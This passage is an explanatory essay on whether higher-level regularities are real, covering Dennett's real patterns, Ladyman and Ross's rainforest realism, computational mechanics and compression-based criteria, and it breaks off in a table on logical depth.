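# Real Patterns and Computational Mechanics: When Higher-Level Regularities Are Real, Predictive and Lasting

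## What question do these accounts try to answer?

Real patterns, rainforest realism and computational mechanics are three accounts of higher-level regularities. People rely on such regularities when they describe a gas by its temperature or a person by their beliefs, leaving out most of the underlying detail. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed the first account, the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross the second, and the physicist James Crutchfield and his colleagues the third. All three accounts tie higher-level structure to compression and prediction, and all give some role to the observer who compresses and predicts.

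The mathematician John Horton Conway devised the Game of Life in 1970. It is a grid of square cells, each either on or off, which changes in discrete ticks under a single rule: a cell with exactly three lit neighbours among its eight is on at the next tick, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell is off. Start with the five lit cells on the left and apply the rule four times:

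```
tick 0    tick 1    tick 2    tick 3    tick 4
.#..      ....      ....      ....      ....
..#.      #.#.      ..#.      .#..      ..#.
###.      .##.      #.#.      ..##      ...#
....      .#..      .##.      .##.      .###
```

The last shape is the same as the first, one cell lower and one cell to the right. Players call it a glider, and on an empty grid it travels diagonally forever. The cells themselves stay in place and only switch on and off, and after eight ticks the glider occupies none of the cells it started on. Dennett (1991) pointed out in *Real Patterns* that there is no motion at the level of cells, while one level up there are persisting objects that travel and change shape as they go.

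Is the glider something in the world, a convenience for whoever is describing the grid, or both? Runestone Academy's textbook section *Realism* first compares gliders to constellations, which people see because they are good at seeing shapes. This suggests that gliders are only a convenience, but the section's next comparisons make that view harder to defend. A hurricane is also only a pattern of air flow, and a human body does not keep the same cells over time either. The glider is also hard to dismiss because predictions based on it turn out so well. If the rest of the grid is dark, after 4,000 ticks it will be 1,000 cells down and 1,000 across. Someone who believes in gliders can work this out with one division, while someone who believes only in cells has to apply the rule 4,000 times to get the same answer.

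### The same puzzle in a box of water

Physics also has higher-level patterns like gliders. *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond* (Wallace 2024) considers a sealed box of fluid a few centimetres across. A micro-description gives full detail, which here means the position and velocity of every atom, or about 6 × 10²⁴ numbers. A macro-description keeps only some features or averages, which here means how density, pressure and temperature vary across the box. The Navier–Stokes equation, the standard law of fluid motion, then gives their later values. The micro-description mentions only atoms and the macro-description only a fluid, which raises the question of what is in the box.

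Wallace finds problems with each of the usual answers. Physicists have derived much of fluid dynamics from the behaviour of atoms, most completely for dilute gases. It would be strange if two theories with such a well-understood mathematical connection described unconnected things, which counts against the view that each theory applies in its own domain and neither is more basic. The view that the fluid simply is the atoms taken together is also difficult to maintain, because the atoms are isolated points in empty space and the fluid is continuous. In the clearest derivations Wallace knows, the fluid corresponds to the slowest-varying waves in the distribution of particles, which are not much like a heap of atoms.

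That leaves instrumentalism, the view that only the atoms exist and "fluid" is a convenient way of talking about them. Wallace replies that classical atoms are not fundamental either. They rest on quantum mechanics, which rests on quantum field theories, which physicists expect to rest on something deeper. Someone who rejects fluids because they are not fundamental must also reject every entity in every well-confirmed theory. I think this argument is decisive against accepting atoms while rejecting fluids. It has less force against someone who is an instrumentalist about every level, though Wallace finds that position close to incoherent.

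Ladyman points out in *Patterns All The Way Up* that the Game of Life is a misleading toy model in some respects. It has a guaranteed bottom level, the finite array of cells, and no one knows whether nature has one. Gliders also show up in only one kind of data, whereas scientists usually come to believe in an object because it shows up in several kinds. Temperature, for example, matters in many settings besides a box of gas, while gliders have no comparable range.

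### Coarse-graining, compression and information

A coarse-graining is a rule that maps many micro-states to one macro-state. If a hundred people each answer yes or no to a question, a micro-state specifies each person's answer, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible micro-states, or about 10³⁰. Counting the yeses and ignoring who gave them is a coarse-graining. It leaves 101 macro-states, and the one with 50 yeses covers about 10²⁹ micro-states. The share of yeses is a macro-variable, a quantity that the coarse-graining fixes, like the temperature of a gas.

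Coarse-grainings are easy to define, though. A pollster could count the yeses among people whose surnames begin with a vowel. The count would be just as accurate, but almost certainly useless for predicting next week's answers. Much of the puzzle about higher-level regularities is what separates useful coarse-grainings from the rest, and whether the difference lies in the people polled or in the pollster.

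One candidate is compression, which means replacing data with a shorter description from which someone can recover it. A bit map, which describes a grid cell by cell, takes a million bits for a grid of a thousand cells by a thousand. If the grid contains only a single glider, 24 bits are enough: ten for the row, ten for the column, and four for the heading and the stage in the cycle. This assumes that sender and receiver have already agreed on what a glider is, and a fair measure of compression must also count the bits needed to specify that.

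Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs the data, with any decoding instructions included. A million alternating digits, 010101 and so on, have a very low Kolmogorov complexity, because a one-line program can print "01" half a million times. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than there are strings of that length. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. Switching to another programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant that does not depend on the data. A more serious limitation is that no algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity for every string, so an observer who fails to find a short description cannot in general conclude that none exists.

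Shannon entropy applies to a source of data with known probabilities, where Kolmogorov complexity applies to a single string. It measures how uncertain an observer is, on average, about the next outcome. For outcomes with probabilities pᵢ it is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits, and for a coin that lands heads with probability p this becomes

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A fair coin gives 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives 0.469 bits, and one that lands heads 99 times in a hundred gives 0.081. These numbers are also limits on compression, so a long record of tosses of the nine-in-ten coin can be compressed, on average, to no less than a little under half its length.

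Mutual information, I(X;Y), is the amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. It equals H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Suppose a friend reports the result of a fair coin toss and is wrong one time in ten. The uncertainty is 1 bit before the report and H(0.1), or 0.469 bits, afterwards, so the report carries 0.531 bits of information about the toss.

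Half of the alternating digits are 0 and half are 1, so an observer who looks only at frequencies computes an entropy of 1 bit per digit, the same as for the fair coin. But the mutual information between neighbouring digits is also 1 bit, so an observer who remembers a single digit can predict the next with certainty.

However, low uncertainty is not the same as rich structure. In *The Calculi of Emergence*, Crutchfield (1994) argues that Kolmogorov complexity and the entropy rate both measure randomness. The entropy rate is the uncertainty per step that remains for an observer who knows the whole past. A million coin tosses score near the maximum on both measures, but few people would call them highly organised.

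### Emergence and the observer

As applied to gliders and fluids, "emergence" means that an observer can find and use new regularities at a higher level, without any new forces being involved. Players of Life know that an "eater", another small configuration, destroys a glider in four ticks and then regains its own shape. This generalisation doesn't mention cells and, unlike the cell rule, it has an exception, since it holds only if no stray debris gets in the way. The whole episode still follows from the cell rule.

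Crutchfield warns that the intuitive definition of emergence, "something new appears", covers almost any system that changes over time unless one says what is new and for whom. He distinguishes pattern formation, in which an outside observer identifies the organisation, from what he calls intrinsic emergence, in which the system itself uses the pattern. In his example, market prices arise from the collective behaviour of traders, who then rely on those prices to decide what to do.

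Even if patterns need someone to pick them out, they need not be a matter of taste. A claim is subjective, in the sense that would be worrying here, if thinking it true is enough to make it true. A claim is observer-relative if it depends on what an observer measures, can compute and wants to predict, but can still be right or wrong once those are fixed. Speed is a familiar example. A passenger can be at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the platform, and neither figure depends on anyone's opinion.

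Crutchfield calls the detection of emergence "inherently subjective", but he explains it by the observer's data, memory, computing time and choice of model class, which makes it observer-relative in the sense above. He also recalls that scientists once denied there were patterns in the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, an oscillating chemical mixture. The mixture behaved the same way before and after they changed their minds. An observer's prior knowledge also matters. Abrahão and Zenil (2021), in *Emergence and Algorithmic Information Dynamics of Systems and Observers*, note that the same phenomenon can look emergent to one observer and reducible to another.

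In *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, McAllister (2026) describes a pattern as "neither entirely of the world nor entirely of the knower", but he is not satisfied with this middle position. He argues that nobody has found a criterion that separates real patterns from spurious ones, and that if any pattern is real, all patterns are.

### Where the three accounts came from

Dennett became interested in patterns through the philosophy of mind. People constantly predict what others will do by attributing beliefs and desires to them, and many philosophers thought that beliefs must be either fully real or fictions. Jerry Fodor took beliefs to be definite structures in the brain, while Paul Churchland expected neuroscientists to discard the idea of beliefs altogether. Dennett wanted a milder realism between these two views. He aimed only to show that such a view is quite possibly right about beliefs, because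 a parallel view is demonstrably right about simpler cases, such as gliders in the Game of Life.

Computational mechanics began with the study of dynamical systems, whose states change over time according to some rule. Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced the basic ideas in 1989, and Crutchfield set out the wider programme in 1994. They wanted to understand phenomena such as chaos, in which a fully deterministic equation can produce behaviour that no observer with limited precision and computing power can predict. This raises the question of where the randomness came from and how much order remains. In the online notes *Computational Mechanics* (1999), Cosma Shalizi reduces the programme to the problems of how to find patterns in data and how some natural objects process information. The method starts by grouping past histories that give the same probabilities for the future.

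The remaining account takes its name from Ross's chapter *Rainforest Realism* (2000), subtitled "A Dennettian Theory of Existence". The rainforest contrasts with the desert landscape of W. V. Quine, Dennett's teacher, who wanted an inventory of the world that contained only physical objects and sets. In 2007 Ladyman and Ross published *Every Thing Must Go*. Urbanomic's *Who's Afraid of Scientism?* describes the book as an attempt to combine Ross's view with Ladyman's ontic structural realism into one metaphysics for the sciences from physics to economics. Ontic structural realism is roughly the thesis that structure is more basic than individual things.

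Ladyman and Ross were concerned with the objects of the special sciences, such as species, markets and chemical bonds, and how those objects relate to physics. Ladyman says that Dennett did not foresee this use of his idea and was sceptical about metaphysics generally. The idea also changed as others adopted it. Wallace uses real patterns to connect a higher level with a lower one, while Ladyman and Ross, as Wallace reads them, use real patterns to connect objects with phenomena at the same level. Ladyman and Ross do not assume that there is a bottom level.

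Groups of interacting AI agents raise the old question in a practical form. Engineers can often inspect each agent's instructions, parameters and messages and still struggle to predict what the group will do. This is partly because each agent's environment consists largely of the other agents, as in the model world that Crutchfield sketched in 1994. Predicting such a group without simulating all of it requires a macro-description that works and some reason to expect it to keep working when the agents change.

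## When is a pattern real, according to Dennett?

Dennett thinks that beliefs are real in roughly the way centres of gravity are. A centre of gravity is only a mathematical point, but engineers use it to work out whether a crane will tip over. Dennett compares it with a well-defined but useless point, the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost. Both points are abstract objects of the same kind, so if only the centre of gravity deserves serious attention, it must be because it helps people describe and predict things. Dennett makes this idea precise using data simple enough to count.

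### Six frames of dots

One computer program printed six frames, A to F. Each frame has ten rows of ninety dots, with ten black dots, then ten white, then ten black and so on, which makes five black bars. Dennett calls this pattern bar code. The program also flipped some dots at random, at a rate that varied from frame to frame. Here is one row, first clean, then with one dot in ten flipped, then with one in three:

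```
##########..........##########..........##########..........##########..........##########
###.##.###..#.......#.########...........##.######.......#..##########........#.####.#####
#..###.##....#....#..###..####.##.#..#.####.###..###...##...##.######.....##..#.#.###..#.#
```

The noise rates run from 1% in frame D to 50% in frame F, according to the reprint of the paper in *Emergence*, edited by Bedau and Humphreys (2008). At 50%, every dot is as likely to be wrong as right, and no trace of the bars remains.

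Dennett resists saying that bar code is present in all six frames, even though one program made them all, because nobody can see it in F and an "indiscernible pattern" sounds to him like a contradiction. To avoid relying on eyesight, he considers how many bits a sender needs to transmit a frame exactly. The bit map takes 900. The alternative is to send the template (ten black, ten white and so on) followed by a list of exceptions. On Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

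| Frame | Dots flipped | Expected exceptions | Bits to list each exception by number | Bits with an efficient code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 90 | 73 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 900 | 422 |
| A, C | 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 730 |
| E | 33% | 297 | 2,970 | 823 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 |

Dennett's sample description of D names each exceptional dot by its number. A number up to 900 takes ten bits, so this works well for D, saves nothing for B, and does worse than the bit map for the noisier frames. A cleverer sender numbers all the possible arrangements of exceptions and sends only the number of the actual one. This takes about 900 × H(p) bits, where p is the noise rate and H is the entropy of a biased coin. Dennett needs the clause "whether or not anyone can concoct it" because a sender who knew only the simple method would wrongly conclude that frame A has no bar code in it.

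These figures leave out the bits needed to describe the template, which might be 50 in a convenient language and 200 in an awkward one. This makes no difference for B, but for E the efficient code saves only 77 bits, so whether bar code is real in E depends on the language. The choice of language matters less with more data. Dennett treats a frame as a window on a much larger world, and in a frame with a hundred times as many dots, the saving at 33% noise would be about 7,700 bits, far more than any sensible language needs to describe the bars.

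A general system for naming frames needs names 900 bits long, because it has to distinguish all 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames. Sending the single letter "D" is therefore not an even better compression.

Frame F raises a difficulty for Dennett's criterion. As he acknowledges in a footnote, computers generate "random" flips with a short deterministic routine. In a large enough frame, the shortest description of F would then very likely be the program that made it, including the bars, so by Dennett's criterion bar code would be in F after all. The difficulty disappears if radioactive decay determines the flips, so it doesn't damage the general idea. But it does show that a short description of a pattern can exist even when nobody could discern the pattern.

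Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, illustrates the same way of counting bits with the string 0110111001101110. The count is deliberately crude, with one bit for every wrong digit and none for the word "repeat". Repeating "01" eight times takes 12 bits, 2 for the model and 10 for its errors. Repeating "01101111" twice takes 10 bits, 8 for the model and 2 for its errors, while quoting the string takes 16. The second model is the shortest of these three descriptions, but repeating "01101110" twice reproduces the string exactly in 8 bits, and that better description exists whether or not an analyst thinks to try it.

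File sizes roughly illustrate this with real images. Tyler Millhouse, a philosopher who has written two papers on Dennett's criterion, compressed six checkerboard images with increasing noise, each originally 65 KB. The compressed files were 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB, as reproduced in Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* However, a general-purpose compressor only shows that a description of a certain length exists. *Complexity, Entropy and the Physics of gzip* warns against using these compressors to estimate entropy rates or algorithmic complexity, because they weren't designed for that.

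### What counts as noise

Observers differ in which patterns they notice. If someone cut frame B into four-bit chunks and wrote each as a hexadecimal digit, a human reader would no longer see the bars, because the chunks would not line up with the blocks of ten. Yet the number of bits needed to describe the data would hardly change. Chess masters can reproduce a position from a real game after a glance but do much worse with randomly placed pieces, while novices find both equally hard. Dennett holds that the patterns were there all along for anyone with the right senses or knowledge to notice.

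Observers also want different things from a description. Someone who needs an exact copy will describe frame A as bar code with a list of exceptions. Someone who cares how much noise there is, but not where it falls, will describe it as bar code with 25% noise. Someone who doesn't care about the noise will call it bar code. By the second standard, A and C show the same pattern, although their dots differ.

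This flexibility creates a problem that Dennett doesn't dwell on. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* points out that randomness becomes very compressible when a description only has to reproduce the statistics of a source instead of one particular signal. For example, tossing a coin is enough to model coin tossing. "Bar code with 50% noise" is also as short as "bar code with 1% noise". So the comparison with the bit map measures how much pattern there is only when the description has to be exact. If the description can allow exceptions, something else has to limit how much it may leave out.

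Dennett's main candidate for a test of whether a pattern is real is success in betting on it. In his example, Jones and Brown bet on the next dot in a series. Jones predicts the dots using a pattern called "bar code" and expects to be wrong a third of the time. Brown has found some order in what Jones regards as noise, and his much more complicated rule is wrong only 5% of the time. Brown says that Jones's pattern is only an appearance. Jones replies that if it were an illusion, he would have lost all his money by now.

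Jones's simpler pattern can earn more than Brown's if it lets Jones bet faster. At even odds and a stake of one dollar, Jones gains 34 cents per bet on average and Brown gains 90. But if Jones can place three bets in the time Brown takes to calculate one, Jones earns $1.02 to Brown's 90 cents. In a frame of 900 dots, listing the exceptions takes about 258 bits for Brown and 823 for Jones, so Brown's whole description is shorter as long as the extra rule takes fewer than 565 bits. Both patterns can give a description shorter than the bit map, and both can make money. Which one to use depends on how quickly the bettor can calculate and how much errors cost.

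Dennett thinks evolution and culture made most such choices for people before anyone deliberated about them. Scientists make them too, as do engineers, who use Newton's mechanics for bridges although Einstein's is more accurate, because the extra accuracy isn't worth the extra work.

### From cells to a chess player

So far the gain from using a pattern has been at most a factor of ten or so. Dennett returns to the Game of Life to show how much larger the gain can be. Players have proved that streams of gliders can, in principle, make up a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program. William Poundstone, who wrote a book about the game, estimated that a self-reproducing machine of this kind would need around 10¹³ cells. On a screen with one-millimetre cells, it would be about three kilometres across and would look like a hazy glow from far enough away to see all of it.

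Suppose this machine is playing chess against itself. An observer can predict the next move by applying the cell rule, which Dennett calls taking the physical stance. The prediction will be perfect, but the observer has to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks, which takes on the order of 10¹⁸ cell updates.

The design stance means assuming that things will work as designed. An observer who takes it can think about gliders and eaters instead of cells, or ignore those too and follow the symbols on the machine's tape. This saves an enormous amount of work, but the predictions will be wrong if stray debris breaks a component.

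An observer can save still more work by taking the intentional stance, treating the system as an agent with beliefs and goals and working out what it would be rational to do. Here the observer looks for the best move on the board, which a person can do in their head, given a scheme for reading configurations of cells as chess moves. The prediction can still fail because of debris, and it can now also fail because the program is bad at chess. When predictions from different stances conflict, Dennett holds that the physical one overrides the design one, which overrides the intentional one. However, almost nobody can do the computation that the physical stance requires.

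Dennett thinks using higher-level patterns saves just as much effort when we predict people. We can easily predict that someone will duck when a brick flies at them, but trying to predict it by tracing photons and neurotransmitters would be hopeless. He also rejects the claim that intentional patterns cause nothing. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more people there will read it and believe that lunch is free. Changing the sign's typeface will affect the crowd much less than changing its meaning.

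### Ella, and what Dennett's realism leaves open

If beliefs are patterns of this kind, two people might find different patterns in the same person. Dennett imagines Brown and Jones each attributing a set of beliefs and desires to Ella. The two sets mostly agree, and both are compact and predict well over the long run. But Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't.

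If Ella does what Brown predicted, Dennett says this need not show that Brown understood her better than Jones did. Jones can treat the failed prediction as noise, just as Brown did after wrongly predicting that Ella would order the steak and not the lobster. Each of them is right in some of their disagreements, and there may be no pattern in who is right that would let either improve. But an interpretation is simply wrong if the person who holds it explains away failure after failure with ever more elaborate stories.

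Dennett accepts that, for at least a few seconds before the act, the facts in Ella's brain would have favoured Brown's interpretation, and that enough detail might have revealed the outcome earlier. But an observer who uses that detail has given up the intentional stance for a lower one. The detail explains what Ella did but doesn't show which set of beliefs was really hers, because both interpreters had agreed to ignore such detail in exchange for easy predictions.

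A numerical example shows how much indeterminacy this involves. Suppose Brown and Jones make 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and each is wrong 100 times. They agree on 900, of which 50 are wrong, and each is right about half of the other 100. A third observer who consults both can be 94% confident where they agree and treat the rest as coin tosses. That lowers the average uncertainty from 0.47 bits per prediction to 0.38, so Brown and Jones are both missing something. Yet the third observer favors neither of them where they disagree, as Dennett would expect.

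A theorem in computational mechanics poses a further challenge to Dennett. The Bactra Review notes that a given signal has an essentially unique smallest model with all the predictive power the signal allows, but it leaves open what this means for Dennett. The theorem suggests that the indeterminacy lasts only while interpreters settle for less than the best prediction. This doesn't refute Dennett, since neither Brown nor Jones has the best possible model. He could accept this limit on the indeterminacy, because the point of the intentional stance is to settle for less than the best prediction.

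Dennett would be wrong if beliefs were sentence-like structures in the brain, as Jerry Fodor thought, because those structures would settle the dispute over Ella. Dennett replies that a clean pattern need not come from a clean mechanism. He made a second set of frames from soft clusters of dots, then repeatedly placed a small window at random on each frame and set all the dots inside it to the majority colour. Sharp edges gradually appeared, although no step in the process drew a bar. Selection can also maintain regularities that no part of a system represents. Dennett and Paul Churchland suspect that language gives beliefs their sharp edges by forcing a complicated brain state into separate words.

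Donald Davidson, whose view was closer to Dennett's, thought that beliefs were real and that rival interpretations were like the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, two ways of recording the same facts. Dennett objects that people using different temperature scales never bet differently as a result, while Brown and Jones sometimes do. This makes Dennett slightly less of a realist than Davidson.

Richard Rorty was less of a realist than either, and held that the pattern exists only in the eyes of those who see it. Dennett replies by comparing interpretation with astrology, which also offers its followers a rich system of patterns. People have made money by selling astrological predictions but not by betting on them. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the success of ordinary psychology is just its users encouraging one another.

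Churchland agreed that ordinary psychology has predicted well so far, but expected neuroscience to replace it. Dennett calls this a hunch and doubts that a description close to the neural bit map would be worth the effort. Champagne (2013), in *Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation*, gives Churchland a better argument. It holds that matter contains no noise, so noise in a theory is a sign that the theory has departed from what exists, and a complete science should use the bit map, however long that takes. Champagne replies that no science works this way. Newton's laws are useful because they compress the positions of the planets and leave out most of the detail. This reply seems right, and it means noise alone is no reason to eliminate beliefs. It doesn't show that beliefs will survive, because neuroscientists might find a different compression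 that predicts better with reasonable effort. Dennett admits this could happen and asks what odds Churchland would accept.

Dennett calls his view mild realism, though at the end of the paper he leaves others to decide whether it is realism or instrumentalism. Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, complains that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate to support this view. The case of Ella lends the complaint some support. Dennett has shown that belief talk can be objectively successful, but many realists wanted to know which beliefs a person has.

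### Can anyone compress real data?

Dennett's frames are artificial, and actual measurements may be different. McAllister (2003), in *Algorithmic randomness in empirical data*, argues that empirical data sets are incompressible, because every data point depends partly on perturbations that fit no pattern. On this view, scientific laws only pick out patterns that the data show with some level of noise, and don't compress the data.

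Wheeler (2019), in *Compressibility and the Algorithmic Theory of Laws*, examines the evidence for this claim. One of McAllister's examples is Johann Balmer's 1884 formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits. The formula matched Balmer's data to within one part in 40,000. McAllister calls this impressive but says the formula doesn't compress the data, because it doesn't reproduce the measurements exactly.

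A formula can compress data without being exact. A prediction accurate to one part in 40,000 saves a sender about 15 bits on every wavelength, and the sender can transmit the remaining digits as they are. Similarly, a quarter of the dots in Frame A are wrong, but using the template still saves 170 bits, before counting the bits needed to describe the template. Perturbations make data incompressible only if they leave nothing predictable in any digit.

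Data full of perturbations can also be compressed in practice. Wheeler describes a reply by Twardy, Gardner and Dowe, who point to dozens of papers that compress data on everything from protein structure to wildfires. Their method, minimum message length, sends a curve that fits the data, then each point's distance from it. If a reading takes 16 bits and the distance is always a whole number from −2 to 2, an efficient code cuts that to about 2.3 bits per reading. Lossless audio formats routinely shrink ordinary sound recordings, which are also full of perturbations, by a third or more and restore every bit.

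Wheeler reports that McAllister (2005), in *Algorithmic Compression of Empirical Data*, answers that such a code still sends one item for every data point, so an infinite data set would still need an infinite message. Wheeler replies that the universe may well be finite. It seems unwise to make the argument depend on cosmology, since 2.3 bits per reading is less than 16 however many readings there are. The general claim that data are incompressible looks false.

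McAllister's chapter in the 2026 MIT Press volume *Dennett's Real Patterns in Science and Nature* makes a different and better argument. McAllister now grants that a formula plus a list of discrepancies is typically shorter than the bit map when the formula accounts for much of the data, but argues that this does not show which patterns correspond to structures in the world. Oceanographers can split measurements of sea level into a large ellipsoid caused by the Earth's rotation, "hills" and "valleys" caused by uneven gravity, and local effects of wind and tides. But any data set is the sum of any string of the same length and some remainder, so being able to split the data this way does not explain why the ellipsoid would be real and the other strings would not.

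One answer is that data can always be split into a pattern and noise, but few of these splits compress the data. Suppose 900 dots chosen at random serve as a template for frame D. The template takes 900 bits to describe, and it will be wrong about half the time, so listing the exceptions takes another 900. The full description is therefore longer than the frame's 900-bit bitmap. Almost all of McAllister's infinitely many patterns fail Dennett's test in this way.

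McAllister also argues against the test itself. Suppose some data contain both a pattern left by a real structure A and a bogus pattern Q, which nothing caused. An experimenter could change the other causes at work and produce new data in which Q, rather than A's pattern, gives the shortest description. Q would then pass the test and A's pattern would fail it, just because the noise had changed.

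There are two problems with this. Dennett only requires a pattern to give a more efficient description of the data than the bit map does, so A's pattern can qualify even when Q does better. And if the experimenter has arranged causes so that Q accounts for much of the new data, then Q has a cause and is no longer bogus in those data. McAllister should agree, because he argues later in the same chapter that every component of a data set has some cause.

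The argument does succeed against a stronger view than Dennett's criterion requires, namely that a structure that fails the test is absent from the world. Enough noise can hide a structure completely. But Dennett speaks of patterns "in some data", and he accepted that frame F lacks a pattern even though its maker had put bars into it. A list of what exists would require a further step from patterns in data to things in the world.

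### Does a macro-description compress anything?

Because high-level models are much simpler than low-level ones, Dennett treats a high-level model, almost without comment, as a compressed description of fine-grained behaviour. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2021), the earlier of Millhouse's two papers, argues that the practice of data scientists complicates this reading and undermines the usual justification for real patterns.

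When a statistician fits a curve to a table of pressures and volumes, the curve compresses the table. But the table contains no positions of atoms, and nobody could recover them from the curve. This might be a problem, because a good compression of the macroscopic data is not necessarily a good compression of the bit map.

Suppose that, in the earlier example of a hundred people answering yes or no, a perfect law gives the number of yeses every week, and that number stays close to 50. Transmitting every individual answer still takes about 96 of the original 100 bits, because the law doesn't specify who said yes. The law therefore saves fewer than four bits a week. Over enough weeks the total saving exceeds the number of bits needed to state the law, so the pattern passes Dennett's test, but the size of the saving doesn't show how well the law predicts the number of yeses. This problem doesn't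 arise in the Game of Life, where a glider specifies every cell it covers, which is one more reason to be careful with that example.

A defender of Dennett can fairly say that the description was never supposed to be exact, since people may choose to ignore noise, but this means giving up the comparison with the bit map for most of science. The defender could instead compress the macroscopic data, such as the weekly totals. But the analyst has then already chosen the variables, and the pollster who counts only people with vowel surnames also has a table of totals. Those totals will fail the test if they follow no rule, but will pass if they follow a dull one, such as staying roughly constant. An analyst can use compression to check whether a table contains a pattern, but not whether it was the right table to draw up.

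### How much interpretation is too much?

In *Really Real Patterns* (2021), Millhouse proposes looking at how much work it takes to read a pattern into a system. For the chess machine in the Game of Life, one fixed rule translates configurations of cells into moves in every game. Someone could also "find" a chess game in the flickering of a candle by using a table that pairs each flicker with a move, but the table would have to contain the whole game. At about five bits a move, an 80-move game takes 400 bits and a thousand such games take 400,000, while the rule for the real chess machine stays the same length.

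By Millhouse's criterion, the shorter the program that can faithfully interpret a system as showing a pattern, the more real the pattern is. In a passage quoted in Geometry Matters, Millhouse explains that the program tends to be shorter when physical states that count as the same in the model resemble each other and differ from states that count as something else. The criterion partly answers the problem about macro-descriptions. A very short program can count a hundred individual answers, so a model of the weekly totals doesn't need to reproduce them.

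The Santa Fe Institute, where Millhouse was a postdoctoral fellow, illustrates the idea with researchers who put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and found a signal that correlated with social perspective-taking. They did this to warn neuroscientists against reading too much into data. The example supports Millhouse less than it seems to, because ordinary compression handles it too. A scan covers thousands of small volumes of tissue, some of which will match almost any signal by chance, and a description that uses the match needs extra bits to specify which ones.

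A useless model can also satisfy Millhouse's criterion if its interpretation is faithful and very simple. For example, a short program can count the yeses among people whose surnames start with a vowel and show that the total never exceeds the number of such people. We still need something like Dennett's bets to show that a pattern is worth having. Millhouse's measure is good at detecting patterns that exist mainly in the interpreter's table, and the choice of programming language matters little when the alternative is a table that grows with every move.

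In *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (University of Arizona, 2026), an interview about the MIT Press volume, co-editor Millhouse recalls that Dennett had planned to write a short response to each chapter but died before he could. The contributors apply his idea to physics, biology, economics, linguistics and cognitive science, and they don't all use the same criterion for when a pattern is real. Wallace holds that real patterns solve only part of the puzzle about levels in physics, and that the rest of the solution is to treat mathematical structure as prior to objects. Ladyman acknowledges that the idea applies so widely partly because it is vague, and says each science has to make it precise in its own way. He and Ross had already tried to tighten it in 2007 by adding that a real pattern must not be redundant given the others.

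## How do Ladyman and Ross exclude redundant patterns?

Dennett's test can show that data contain some pattern, but Suñé and Martínez (2019) point out in *Real patterns and indispensability* that Dennett gives no guidance on whether any particular candidate is a pattern in the data. The five bars in frame B make a shorter description possible, but so do the leftmost bar alone and the five bars together with a list of ten randomly picked exceptions. Someone listing the patterns in the frame would not want to include all three.

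Information theorists separate regularity from noise by looking for a simple set of which the data are a typical member. They describe the set, then give the data's position in a numbered list of its members. In the efficient code for Dennett's frames, the set contains every frame with a given number of exceptions to the bars, and the sender transmits the actual frame's position in the list. The best code of this kind is about as short as the shortest program for the data.

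However, this method finds all the regularity at once, and scientists usually study parts of it. Geneticists study CpG islands, stretches of DNA where the base C is unusually often followed by G, although nobody could reconstruct a genome from a map of them. The method may also discard too much. In the worm *C. elegans*, clusters of the bases A and T recur about every ten bases in stretches that make up a tenth of the genome, and they seem to help keep inserted genes active. Geneticists need to know this spacing, but Suñé and Martínez expect the method to treat it partly as noise because it could probably have been different.

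### The 2007 definition

Ladyman and Ross want to count only those patterns that a complete description of the data requires, which Suñé and Martínez call the non-redundancy principle. In *Every Thing Must Go*, Ladyman and Ross call a pattern real if it meets these conditions:

- It is projectible.
- It has a model that carries information about some data, in an encoding of lower logical depth than the bit map of those data.
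- No physically possible device could compute those data from information about another real pattern of lower logical depth.

A pattern is projectible if it supports correct predictions about cases nobody has observed. For example, an astronomer can use the law of gravitation to calculate where Mars will be next year from the present positions and velocities of the planets. The law is projectible because it works for many starting positions. Ladyman and Ross require a pattern to work for many cases because otherwise a computer with the single rule "given these positions, output that one" would qualify.

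Suñé and Martínez doubt that this is enough, because a programmer could join a thousand inputs into one long input, do the same with their outputs, and store the pair. They instead require the machine that does the calculation to be very simple, so that nobody can hide the answers inside it.

McAllister's more basic objection is that projectibility has no bearing on what is real. Any pattern fits any new data with some amount of noise. A failed prediction shows only that the noise has increased, and any limit on acceptable noise would be arbitrary. He also imagines a data set containing every observation that scientists will ever make. Knowing the order in which they made and checked their predictions would not help us identify which patterns in it are real.

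But chance provides a non-arbitrary limit. A copy of Dennett's frame F fits F perfectly but gets about half the dots wrong in any other frame of pure noise, which is no better than tossing a coin. The bar code pattern gets a quarter of the dots wrong in frame A and would do equally well in the next frame from the same program. McAllister is right that the order of events doesn't matter, but projectibility doesn't depend on their order. Someone could fit a pattern to half of the complete data set and test it on the other half.

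The definition mentions models partly because scientists often have no direct access to a pattern. Nobody can inspect the interior of the Sun, for instance, but astrophysicists have models of it. The definition is not circular, even though its last condition uses the term "real pattern", because that condition only refers to patterns of lower logical depth. One could in principle start with the shallowest candidates and work upwards.

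### Logical depth

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The string's logical depth is the number of steps that program takes to run. A short program can take many steps, so a string with low Kolmogorov complexity can have high logical depth.

| Data | Shortest program | Its running time |
|---|---|---|
| A million alternating digits | very short | about a million steps |
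| A million coin tosses | about a million bits | about a million steps |
| A million-cell Life grid, still active a million ticks after starting from a small seed | short | up to a trillion steps |

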